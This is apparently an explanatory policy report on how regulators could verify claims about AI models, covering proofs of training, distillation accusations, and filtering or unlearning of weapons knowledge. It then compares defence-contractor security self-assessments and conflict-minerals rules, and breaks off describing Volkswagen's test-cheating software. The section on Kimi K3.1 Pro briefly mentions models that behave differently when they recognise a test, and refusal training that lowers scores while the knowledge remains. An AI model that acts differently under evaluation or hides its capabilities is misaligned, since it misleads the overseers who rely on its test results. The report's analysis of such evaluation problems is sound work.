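A zero-knowledge proof of the whole training run could rule out even one added article, because it would cover every step from the initial weights to the final ones. But such proofs are slow to produce. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report that an earlier system called Kaizen needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image classifier. At that rate, a million steps would take 28 years, and each step of a large language model requires far more computation. They consider such proofs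 impractical for large language models with current techniques.

Under one proposal, a developer would prove a model's loss on texts that an auditor chooses. The developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights, which fixes them without revealing them. The auditor then chooses the texts, so the developer can't adapt the model to them. For a model with 13 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues proved the main operations in 131 seconds and checked them in less than half a second. They timed these operations separately, so a complete proof may take longer.

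With this method, a newspaper could reliably obtain a model's loss on its investigative article even if the model's weights are secret. That would remove one obstacle to membership inference, but the newspaper still couldn't establish the test's false-positive rate. The proof verifies the model's current loss on a text but doesn't show how training produced that loss.

Hardware attestation is much faster because the chip trains the model normally and only has to sign a statement afterwards. The overhead comes mainly from encrypting the data that chips send each other. In January 2025, Jonghyun Lee and colleagues found that each training step on four secured NVIDIA chips took 8 times as long on average, and up to 41.6 times as long for one model. Newer chips encrypt these connections in hardware, which should reduce the slowdown considerably.

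An outsider has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the security of the signing key. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted such keys from Intel and AMD systems using a device costing less than $1,000, attached between a server's processor and its memory. The attack requires physical access to the server, so it is less of a concern for a customer who rents computers from a reputable cloud provider. But a developer under investigation may own the data centre and therefore have that access.

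### Models without these records

All of these methods require preparation. A secured chip can't sign a computation that has already finished, and a developer can produce a zero-knowledge proof of an old run only if it kept enough records to reconstruct every step.

Meta may still have some of Llama 3's checkpoints, since developers routinely save them, and a verifier could rerun the training between them. Choi and colleagues ran some of their tests on Pythia, a family of models whose developer published its checkpoints and the exact order of the data. But if a developer did not derive the random seed from the dataset before training, it may have had years to construct a false log. In the crudest version, the developer would claim that training started from the finished weights.

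The same gap affects newer models built on old ones. A start-up that trains Llama 3 further on medical texts could document its own training perfectly and still have no proof of what Meta trained the original model on. Jia and colleagues allow a log to start from an existing model only if that model has a valid proof of its own.

### Accusations of distillation

All these methods also assume that the developer cooperates, at least outwardly. But in disputes over distillation, the accuser usually has no access to the accused developer's records. Distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model, is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors.

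In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Accused developer | Exchanges | How Anthropic says it identified the developer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Request metadata led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
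| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Metadata and infrastructure, with timing that fitted its product plans |

In July a White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build its Kimi K3 model, according to *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026). On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

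The advisory describes how the companies allegedly got access, for example through "transfer stations", which resell access and hide who is using it. Its sections on DeepSeek and Moonshot list the American models they used and the skills they wanted, but don't explain how the agencies established that those models' answers went into training.

Some of the dates are also hard to reconcile. The agencies write that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek used several models, including GPT-5, to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025, months before GPT-5. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. One careless list doesn't refute the accusation, but it is a reason to want the underlying evidence.

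China rejected the advisory the next day. A foreign ministry spokesperson urged the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The commerce ministry called the claims groundless and accused the US of a double standard, saying that American companies use distillation too (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

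There is better public evidence that distillation takes place in China at all. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In a 2025 paper, for example, Alibaba researchers themselves described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. But an openly published experiment is weak evidence about how a company built its leading models.

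The importance of distillation is also in dispute. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several.

### What logs and fingerprints can show

Query logs are good evidence that someone collected a model's outputs. An honest customer might ask for a detailed data analysis, but tens of thousands of variations on the same prompt from hundreds of coordinated accounts are hard to explain as ordinary use. Anthropic reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

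Identifying who is behind the accounts is harder. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed these requests with those of unrelated customers. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's attribution without the metadata, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses.

Even a perfect log records only the answers the server sent, not what the customer did with them. The customer may have trained a model on them, used them to compare models or thrown them away. The number of exchanges doesn't establish whether the customer trained on them either. At an assumed 1,000 tokens each, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would equal one part in 100,000 of Llama 3's training data. But according to AsiaOne, a Shanghai team used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to prepare training examples for a model with 72 billion weights, so a small, well-chosen collection may be useful.

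To connect the answers to a student model, the accuser has to test that model. A model that calls itself Claude or writes like it is weak evidence, because people post Claude's answers all over the web, where an ordinary crawl will collect them. A watermark in the teacher's answers would be much better evidence. The advisory recommends subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training. If the developer chose the alterations at random, they could also serve as canaries.

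For example, Anthropic could plant one of 1,000 equally plausible versions of an unusual phrase in its answers to suspicious accounts and later check whether that version has the lowest loss in the suspected student model. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba have published the weights of many models, so Anthropic could often calculate the losses itself. But the student's developer might rewrite the answers before training, as the Alibaba researchers did with theirs. A match also wouldn't show whether the developer had collected the answers itself or bought them from someone else.

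Direct copying of weights is easier to detect than distillation. The order of a model's internal units is arbitrary, so two models trained from separate random starting points should not match unit by unit. In 2025 Sally Zhu and colleagues used this fact to build a statistical test, which compares the similarity of two models before and after shuffling one model's units. They tried it on 210 pairs of models with public weights and identified every related pair. The test would not flag a distilled model that started from its own random weights, even if all of its training data came from the original model.

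### Rules about a model's ancestry

This difference matters for American rules on military purchasing. The defence act for 2026 restricts the use of DeepSeek's AI and of "successor" AI from High Flyer, the investment firm behind DeepSeek, or from companies connected to High Flyer. Freshfields' *AI supply chain and security* notes that the restriction also covers AI from companies that High Flyer supported or in which it indirectly owns 20%. A contractor can mostly check whether a model is restricted by finding out who made it, provided the model still has its original name.

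In a November report on a joint investigation of Chinese models in American business, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. The investigators found much of this use hard to track.

Section 1651 of the Senate's draft defence act for 2027 would extend the restrictions to models "substantially derived" from those of DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and other Chinese companies, whether through further training, compression, merging or distillation, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. The section was not yet law in mid-October. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that the full House and the Senate's armed services committee had each passed a version of the wider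 bill by then.

If its supplier let it see the weights, a contractor could compare them to check for further training, compression or merging. To check for distillation, it would need the supplier's complete training records, and somebody would have to decide how much output from Chinese models makes a model "substantially" derived. If an American start-up used answers from Kimi K3 for 2% of its training data, the start-up might not know whether the rule applied.

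## Removing dangerous knowledge from a model

The Senate's draft defence act would restrict a model because of where it came from. Governments also worry about what any model can do, above all whether it can help someone make a biological weapon or break into computers. A developer can try to remove such knowledge by filtering documents out of the training data, or by making the model unlearn it after training. European law lets the developer choose either method or neither.

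### A duty to reduce risk

The AI Act does not require developers to remove dangerous knowledge. Marino and colleagues explain that Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to "mitigate" that risk. This category is meant for the most capable models, and the act uses a training run of 10^25 arithmetic operations as a threshold. Article 9, which covers high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants, requires "elimination or reduction" of known risks as far as technically feasible, but it too allows any remaining risk that is judged acceptable.

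The EU's code of practice is voluntary, according to CSET, and its safety chapter describes how developers can comply with Article 55. Developers that sign the code must decide whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable before they go ahead, and must reduce any that are not. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), their measures "can include" filtering and cleaning the training data. The law firm BCLP, in *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists filtering among measures that "may be appropriate", together with changing a model's behaviour and giving people access in stages. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* suggests that filtering is compulsory, but that doesn't fit the code, under which developers must reach an acceptable level of risk and can choose how to do so.

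A developer that has filtered nothing can therefore comply if its other safeguards are good enough. It must send the AI Office a report on the model's risks before putting the model on the market. In a statement included in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the code's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these obligations, so the office could probably study each report closely. The office can ask for records to check a developer's claims about filtering, but it has to test the model to check a claim that the model cannot help anyone make a weapon.

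China comes closer to requiring removal, because under its chatbot standard, companies are supposed to filter unlawful content out of their training data. But the standard is formally a recommendation, and it limits only the training data, not what the finished model can do.

Some biosecurity researchers want governments to restrict the most hazardous biological data, such as measurements that link a virus's genes to how easily it spreads. If laboratories released such data only to approved users, a regulator could check who had obtained it, which is far easier than finding out what knowledge a model contains. The restriction would not affect data that is already public or models already trained on it.

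### Filtering before training

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether filtering training data can prevent a language model from learning biology that might be useful for weapons. The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They kept the design and amount of training the same but filtered the models' data differently.

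The filter first searched each document for terms on a blocklist, which another language model had compiled from 24,453 specialist documents. About 92% of the main collection contained too few of these terms to need further review. The strict version of the filter removed the rest. A milder version treated the main collection in the same way, but in the last part of training it passed the flagged documents to a classifier, a small program trained on examples labelled by experts, and removed only those classified as hazardous. This cut the removals in that part from 9.36% of documents to 4.96%, so the classifier cleared nearly half of the documents that the blocklist had flagged.

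Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. At that rate it would add at most $460,000 to a $46 million run. The team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. Models protected by the best existing safeguards, which developers add after the main training, withstood less than a tenth as much. But 300 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the amount of text the models originally trained on. The experiment shows that filtering makes the knowledge much harder to restore, but someone who trained the models for longer on more text might still succeed.

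These models were also small and not very capable. The team trained them only until the unfiltered one correctly answered half the questions on a biology test where guessing would have scored 25%. A leading model trains on far more text, so it has more chances to learn from hazardous documents that the filter missed, and it is better at combining what it learns.

Filtering appeals to regulators because it leaves records. An auditor can inspect the blocklist and the classifier, and search the filtered data for hazardous documents they missed. Even a few such documents may matter, and a random sample like the one in China's standard would almost certainly miss them. Searching the whole collection with a different classifier would work better, since the developer's own would miss the same documents again. The auditor would also need proof that the developer trained the model on this collection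 and not another.

### Unlearning afterwards

Filtering can't help with an existing model unless the developer retrains it. Researchers have therefore tried to make finished models unlearn dangerous knowledge, and they have usually measured success with a test called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Nathaniel Li and colleagues published the test in 2024, with 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They also presented an unlearning method that lowered one model's biology score to not far above chance.

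The questions are a proxy for dangerous knowledge, because a public test about how to build weapons would spread the knowledge it was meant to measure. They cover related but harmless matters, such as laboratory techniques that have both peaceful and hostile uses. A model could lose this related knowledge and still retain dangerous knowledge that no question covers.

Multiple-choice scores can also overstate what a model knows. A model that scores 50% with four options per question may know only a third of the answers and guess the rest, since 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2. It may also find the right option through a shortcut, such as a clue in the wording. O'Brien and colleagues prepared a more robust set of questions to address this.

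A low score after unlearning may not last. O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred steps of further training, and often far fewer, have consistently undone existing techniques for making models resist tampering.

The knowledge may return so quickly because unlearning never removed it. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested this in 2024 by retraining unlearned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have lost and asking about others. The models regained 88% of their earlier accuracy on facts that the retraining had not mentioned. They could hardly have learned those facts from the retraining, so the weights must still have held them.

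A regulator could check a developer's claim the same way. The regulator would give the same additional training to the unlearned model and to a model that had never trained on the material, then compare how fast they improved. If the unlearned model improved much faster, the developer had probably hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. The filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* make this comparison possible for one area of biology. For a leading commercial model, somebody would first have to pay for a second version trained on filtered data.

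| | Filtering before training | Unlearning afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Works on existing models | Only if the developer trains them again | Yes |
| Further training withstood | Up to 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance* | Usually several hundred steps at most |
| What an auditor can examine | The filter and the filtered data | The model before and after |
| Main doubt | What the filter missed, and what the model can work out | Whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden |

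### An 81% score after removal

Moonshot, one of the Chinese companies that American agencies accuse of distillation, has tried removal on a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026 and planned to publish the weights for. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the model has around 3 trillion parameters, more than 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data before releasing the weights. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still above the previous Kimi model's 33%.

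The removal doubled the share of tasks that Kimi K3.1 Pro failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model kept about five sixths of its improvement over its predecessor. It therefore still gives more reason to worry about hacking than the older model, from which Moonshot had not deliberately removed anything.

A regulator can conclude from a score of 81% that the model is still good at hacking, at least in tests like this one, but not that Moonshot left the material in. The filter may have missed a great deal, or it may have caught everything and the model hacks with what it learned from ordinary programming. The score would be the same either way, so the regulator would need to examine the filter and the data to tell which happened.

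A low score would not have proved removal either. A developer can train a model to refuse hacking tasks, which lowers its score but leaves the knowledge in the weights. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test.

If the test had 100 separate tasks, chance could plausibly explain even a 9.5-point drop between two equally able models, though with 1,000 tasks it almost certainly could not. The regulator would also need to know whether the two versions differed only in the removal. *Deep Ignorance* could attribute its result to the filter because it compared filtered models with matching models trained without the filter. A company preparing a release usually changes many things at once, and any of them can raise or lower a score.

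### How the ability survives

Hacking may be especially hard to remove from a model because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming. Someone who can find and fix a flaw in a program already knows most of what they need to exploit it. Moonshot describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a rival to the top American models in coding, and it could hardly remove everything that helps with hacking without damaging the coding ability it wants to sell.

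Some dangerous biology probably depends more on particular facts, such as the result of an experiment that nobody could predict from a textbook. A model that wasn't trained on the result can't easily work it out. This may be one reason filtering looked more effective in *Deep Ignorance* than in Moonshot's case, although the models and tests differ too much for a direct comparison. It also suggests that a regulator shouldn't expect one filtering rule to work equally well for every danger.

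A model can also look up what it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use hazardous information when it was included in the prompt, for example by a search tool. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can control what the search tool returns, but someone who has downloaded the weights can connect the model to any documents.

The team therefore combined filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful topics. Circuit breaking complemented filtering by offering some protection when the question included the dangerous information. None of the defences they tested withstood an attack that both trained the model further and supplied it with that information.

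Moonshot said in October that it would publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can train the model further on the material the company removed. The 81% score is for Moonshot's own version, and a retrained version could score higher.

Removing dangerous knowledge from an open model is still useful, because the knowledge stays out until someone restores it, while output filters and monitoring stop working once somebody else runs the model. Regulators would benefit from knowing how much effort restoring it takes. They could ask developers of open models to report a test score at release, another after a fixed amount of further training, and a third with a search tool connected. These scores would not prove that the knowledge was absent, but they would show what a determined user could achieve much more accurately than the release score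 alone.

### When the test itself may be a crime

All of these checks depend on someone being able to test the model lawfully. In the UK, this was doubtful for images of child sexual abuse, which are illegal to make even with AI. A developer that tested its safeguards by asking its own image generator for such an image risked committing a crime.

In November 2025, the Home Office minister David Hanson wrote that companies either were legally blocked from testing for such material or faced significant legal risk, so they could not identify when safeguards failed (Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*). The same applied to extreme pornography and to intimate images made without the person's consent.

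A bill then before Parliament already included a power to authorise testing for child abuse images. The government proposed to extend that power to other kinds of material and to advice on grooming children. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that technology companies and child safety charities could become "authorised testers" and examine models before release, though some campaigners wanted the government to go further.

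The bill became the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, and section 111 has been in force since 29 June. The section allows the Secretary of State to make regulations that create defences for authorised testers, who may investigate whether somebody made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or whether anyone could use it for that purpose. The regulations can set conditions, make it a crime to break them, and impose fees. A tester faces the same legal risk as before until the Secretary of State has made the regulations and authorised that tester.

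These restrictions make sense, because a defence open to anyone who claimed to be testing a model would also help people who wanted the images. But the restrictions limit who can check a developer's claims. An independent researcher who doubts that a model is safe can't test it and must rely on the results of those with permission.

The act also makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply an image generator "made or adapted for use for creating" child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. This offence had not come into force by August 2026. The government's factsheet on the law, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), says that offenders train ordinary models on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, then sell the results. It says the offence is aimed at these offenders and will not criminalise AI developers. The offence depends on what somebody made or adapted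 the model to do, so it probably does not cover a general image generator merely because a determined user could misuse it.

Under this offence, merely possessing a file of weights can be a crime. A defendant has a defence if they did not know what the file was and had no cause to suspect it, but they must prove this.

Such files will be hard for the police to find. The factsheet describes a scan that takes about 15 seconds and lets border officers check a phone or laptop for images already in a police database. The scan can't detect new images, and a similar database of known models would miss any copy that someone had trained a little further, because the extra training changes the weights. Officers would have to run a suspicious model to see what it produces, or find the pictures and training records that show what its maker intended.

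The act makes testing possible for ordinary developers but does not require it. A company can release its image generator untested, without seeking authorisation, and not breach either section. If it gets authorisation and its testers never obtain an illegal image, it has evidence that certain attempts failed. Until now, it could not safely collect that evidence.

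## Signed statements in defence contracting and mineral supply chains

Governments relied on companies' own statements long before anyone asked what an AI model contains. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, lets suppliers grade their own computer security. A separate US rule requires companies to investigate whether their products contain minerals from a conflict zone. An inspector can check in an afternoon whether a supplier has encrypted its laptops, but perhaps nobody can determine where the tin in a particular phone was mined.

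### A score out of 110

The Pentagon buys from about 200,000 companies, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, which audits the government for Congress. Many of these companies hold "controlled unclassified information", which a law or government policy requires them to protect even though it is not secret. A machine shop that makes missile brackets might have such information in the drawings on its computers.

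The Pentagon requires these contractors to meet the 110 security requirements in NIST SP 800-171, a document published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The requirements cover areas including who can log in, how the company encrypts files and what it does after a breach.

The machine shop starts with 110 points and subtracts one, three or five for each requirement it has not met, depending on how serious the gap is. The lowest possible score is −203. The shop enters its score in a Pentagon database, which does not hold the evidence for the score.

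Contractors do admit to failures. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) describes a survey of 302 contractors whose average score was 51, up from 33 the year before. A company with a score of 51 has failed at least 13 requirements. But only 65% of the contractors were very or extremely confident that their score, which the government relies on, was accurate, compared with 89% in 2025 and 94% in 2024. CyberSheath, which published the survey, sells help with these rules, so it benefits from such doubts. Confidence may also have fallen because contractors have begun examining their systems more carefully.

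### What government auditors found

The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019), requested by the Secretary of Defense, tested whether contractors were protecting this information. According to PubKGroup's *Findings of DoD Audit and Recommendations for Cyber Enforcement*, the audit reviewed nine contractors' systems and found that some had not scanned their networks for weaknesses or had left serious ones unfixed. Inside Defense reports that contractors also failed to consistently use multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The military services and defence agencies had no process for checking any of this.

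A 2022 audit by the DoD Inspector General found similar failures. Five contractors had no automated controls on the use of removable media such as USB sticks, four left unused accounts open for long periods, and two had not encrypted the hard drives of their workstations. The auditors blamed contracting officers for not verifying compliance.

The Pentagon had introduced a rule in 2020 that required those officers to check, but it applied only to new contracts and to existing ones extended after November of that year.

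Nine contractors are too few to show how common these failures were among 200,000 suppliers. The audits do show that a signed contract was not enough to make companies meet the requirements, and that auditors could find the gaps when asked to look.

### What a false score can cost

The False Claims Act lets the US government recover up to three times its losses, plus a penalty per claim, from anyone who knowingly makes false claims for government money. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a contractor that invents a score without checking its systems can be liable even if it didn't know the real score. Private citizens can sue on the government's behalf and keep up to 30% of the money recovered, which gives employees a reason to report their employer.

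MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, paid $4.6 million in 2025. It had reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 its consultant told it that the correct score was −142, but MORSECORP didn't update the database until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it.

Two more companies settled in the autumn of 2026. Honeywell Aerospace agreed to pay $2,042,518 over alleged failures to meet the security requirements in a Pentagon contract (Justice Department, *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M*, 2026). ILC Dover, another aerospace company, settled for $13 million on 3 November. *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government* (Starks, 2026) reports that the company did not admit liability and that its parent company said it had fixed the problems before settling. The whistleblower's lawyers call the sum a record for a cybersecurity case under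 the act (Whistleblower Law Collaborative, *ILC Dover Agrees to Pay Record High $13 Million*, 2026).

Whistleblowers started the ILC Dover case and, according to *Honeywell Aerospace to Pay Over $2M* (Smoak, 2026), the Honeywell case. A penalty, however large, deters a company only if it thinks somebody might discover the falsehood. The US Small Business Administration estimates that a small firm can spend about $388,600 on compliance even if it assesses itself, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). Suppose the machine shop spends nothing, reports a perfect score and would have to pay $2 million if caught. Lying saves it money on average unless the chance of discovery is above about 19%. If the payment were $13 million, a 3% chance would be enough to deter it. A small firm would probably pay less than Honeywell did, though it might also lose its contracts.

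A false security score is fairly easy to discover later, because the shop's network administrator knows that the laptops are unencrypted, and a consultant's report or an old email may prove that the managers knew too. An insider also exposed Cambridge Analytica's false deletion certificates. But a whistleblower can reveal only what somebody inside the company knows. An engineer can report that a developer trained on a pirated library, but no employee can expose a false statement about whether the weights still contain a woman's address if nobody at the company knows.

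### Adding outside assessors

Because contractors had not met the requirements consistently, the Pentagon set up the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020. The first version drew complaints about its complexity and cost, and the Pentagon simplified it. The final rule, the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), makes verification the purpose of the programme. It has three levels:

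| Level | Information the company handles | Requirements | Who assesses the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The company or, if the information is defence-related, an accredited outside firm, every three years |
| 3 | Critical controlled unclassified information | 134 | A Pentagon assessment centre, every three years |

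Companies at every level must also affirm each year that they still comply, so outside assessment adds to the signed statement rather than replacing it. A company that passes an assessment in March and switches off its protections in April would have to lie the next time it signs.

The Pentagon planned to introduce the programme over three years. The start dates for the last two phases come from SureShield's *CMMC 2.0 Enforcement Timeline 2025–2028*, a vendor's guide.

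| Phase | Planned start | What it would add | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 November 2025 | Self-assessment at levels 1 and 2 | In force |
| 2 | 10 November 2026 | Outside assessment at level 2 | Suspended |
| 3 | 10 November 2027 | Wider outside assessment, and level 3 for high-risk work | Suspended |
| 4 | 10 November 2028 | All levels in full | Suspended |

### What an assessor can inspect

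MITRE (2024), a non-profit that does research for the US government, called independent in-person audits "a fundamental necessity" for ensuring that contractors meet the requirements. Such audits are possible because an assessor can observe most of what the requirements cover. For example, an assessor can check multifactor authentication by watching an employee log in, and can find unused accounts by comparing the list of accounts with the date each was last used.

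Assessors often need to check only a sample. If the machine shop has many laptops and a fifth of them are unencrypted, an assessor who examines 20 at random has about a 99% chance of finding at least one unencrypted laptop. The shop can then encrypt all its laptops, and the assessor can return to check.

This is why the Pentagon could plan to move from self-assessment to inspection, which gives stronger evidence, while keeping the same 110 requirements for contractors. A regulator cannot take the same step to check whether someone's address has been removed from a model, because no setting in the weights shows whether it is gone.

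Inspection of contractors has limits too. An assessor examines only the systems that the company says hold protected information, so they can miss drawings on an undeclared laptop. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports complaints that the government marks such information inconsistently, so even an honest company may be unsure which files count. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wants the programme to depend less on assessments that describe a single moment. The programme also still uses the previous version of its NIST standard, although NIST published a new one in May 2024.

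### Costs and too few assessors

By December 2025 the programme's accreditation body had authorised 92 firms to carry out outside assessments, and there were 633 certified assessors. Another 14 firms had passed the Pentagon's own security assessment but were waiting for authorisation. Experts quoted in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) said the Pentagon needed thousands of assessors rather than about 100. They appear to mean firms, since there were already several hundred individual assessors.

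If a quarter of the 200,000 suppliers needed an outside assessment every three years, the 92 firms would have to complete about 16,700 a year. Each firm would have to finish about one every two days, including weekends.

GAO found that the Pentagon had not planned for a shortage of assessors. Officials said that such factors were outside their control and that they could waive the requirement where necessary. GAO replied that frequent waivers could defeat the programme's purpose of verifying compliance. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendation to document these risks and plan for them.

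Cost was the other main complaint, especially from small businesses, which make up roughly three quarters of the suppliers. The Pentagon had estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on its type. The Small Business Administration estimates that the whole cost of compliance is up to about $593,800 for a small firm that needs an outside assessment.

That figure is often a poor guide to the cost of verification, because a firm that assesses itself may still spend $388,600. If the two estimates are comparable, outside assessment accounts for about a third of the total. Much of the rest presumably pays for security that contractors had already promised to provide. A company that had met all 110 requirements from the start would need to spend less than one that had only reported a good score.

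### The suspension in July 2026

The Pentagon suspended Phase 2 on 13 July 2026, four months before it was due to begin. The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) blames "prohibitive compliance costs" and bureaucracy, and argues that the programme was driving innovative companies out of defence work. *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* (Stanciuc, 2026) also mentions the shortage of assessors.

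Contractors must still meet the security requirements and assess themselves, and the government will conduct some assessments itself. But officials may not demand an outside assessment, even where they think a contract needs one. The DoD CIO's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures* tells them to remove requirements for outside assessments from open invitations to bid, and from existing contracts at the next extension or amendment.

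The Pentagon asked companies for their views and received more than 1,100 responses. Over half supported the suspension, though companies that disliked the programme had the most reason to write. In CyberSheath's survey, 90% of contractors favoured a legal minimum for cybersecurity and 77% considered their compliance budgets at least adequate, but only 1% felt completely ready for certification. Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer, opposes any loosening of the standard in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (Arrington, 2026).

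A task force had 60 days to recommend reforms. In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps. The request for companies' views covered "optimizing self-attestation capabilities", according to the SBA Office of Advocacy, so the Pentagon may decide to improve signed statements instead of bringing back outside assessment for everyone. As of early December, no new start date for Phase 2 was publicly known.

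The Pentagon could compromise by assessing a random sample of contractors. If it assessed 5% of them each year, a company that lied for five years would have about a 23% chance of being assessed. In the machine shop's case, that would be just enough for a $2 million penalty to deter lying, even without a whistleblower. Sampling would also need far fewer assessors than assessing every company.

### Minerals of unknown origin

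Inspecting a company's own premises helps much less when its suppliers hold the facts. Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a US financial reform law, concerns conflict minerals, whose sale may finance armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and nearby countries. In 2012 the SEC, the US securities regulator, adopted a rule that requires companies to inquire into the origin of their minerals but not to know it. The rule included a temporary category, "DRC conflict undeterminable", for products whose status a company could not establish.

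Suppose a phone maker wants to trace the tin in its circuit boards through a chain of five companies. If each can identify the source of 80% of what it sells, and the gaps are independent, the phone maker can trace only about a third of its tin. A duty to know the origin would push it to guess or to accept a supplier's doubtful certificate. It could meet a duty to inquire, however, and the regulator could check whether it wrote to its suppliers, read their replies and followed up on the missing ones.

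An "undeterminable" category also lets a company admit that it doesn't know without breaking the law, but it may remove the reason to find out. A phone maker that keeps investigating has to pay for the work and may discover that its tin financed a militia. If it stops early, it can truthfully give the same answer every year. A time limit on the category pushes companies to improve their records, but they can't obtain records that no supplier kept. When the limit expires, the regulator must extend it, punish companies for not knowing or accept weaker evidence.

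A regulator could instead let the phone maker keep answering "undeterminable" but require it to document more work each year. The company might have to name the suppliers that did not reply, explain what it had done about them and report how much of its tin it had traced.

The rule also faced the free-speech objection that xAI now raises against California's disclosure law. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled against part of the rule because it compelled speech. A government takes a greater legal risk when it makes companies publish a judgment about their own products than when it asks what steps they took to investigate those products.

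## Inspection for absence in vehicle emissions and nuclear disarmament

Under the conflict minerals rule, a phone maker could for a time answer that it did not know where its tin came from. Other regimes require a definite answer about whether something is absent. Car regulators have to establish that an engine's software does not cheat in emissions tests. In the early 1990s, nuclear inspectors had to establish that South Africa had no bombs left and no hidden uranium for making more. Volkswagen deceived the car regulators for years, while the nuclear inspectors reached a conclusion that has held up since.

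### A test that a car could recognise

A manufacturer needs a certificate from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it can sell a new car model in the United States. For the emissions test, the car stands on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a prescribed pattern of speeds. The main American pattern, FTP-75, lasts 1,877 seconds, covers 17.77 km and averages 34 km/h. *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, explains that regulators publish these conditions so that anyone can repeat the test fairly. But manufacturers therefore also know exactly what a test looks like.

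Volkswagen could not build a diesel engine that met the American limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx) and still appealed to buyers. According to the US Department of Justice's case against IAV, one of Volkswagen's engineering contractors, a Volkswagen employee asked IAV in November 2006 to help design software that would cheat the test. The engineers called it the "acoustic function". Contag and colleagues worked out its logic from the engine computer's program and from technical documents that car enthusiasts trade online:

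1. When the engine starts, the software checks that temperatures and air pressure are within wide limits. They nearly always are, so the car starts in its clean mode.
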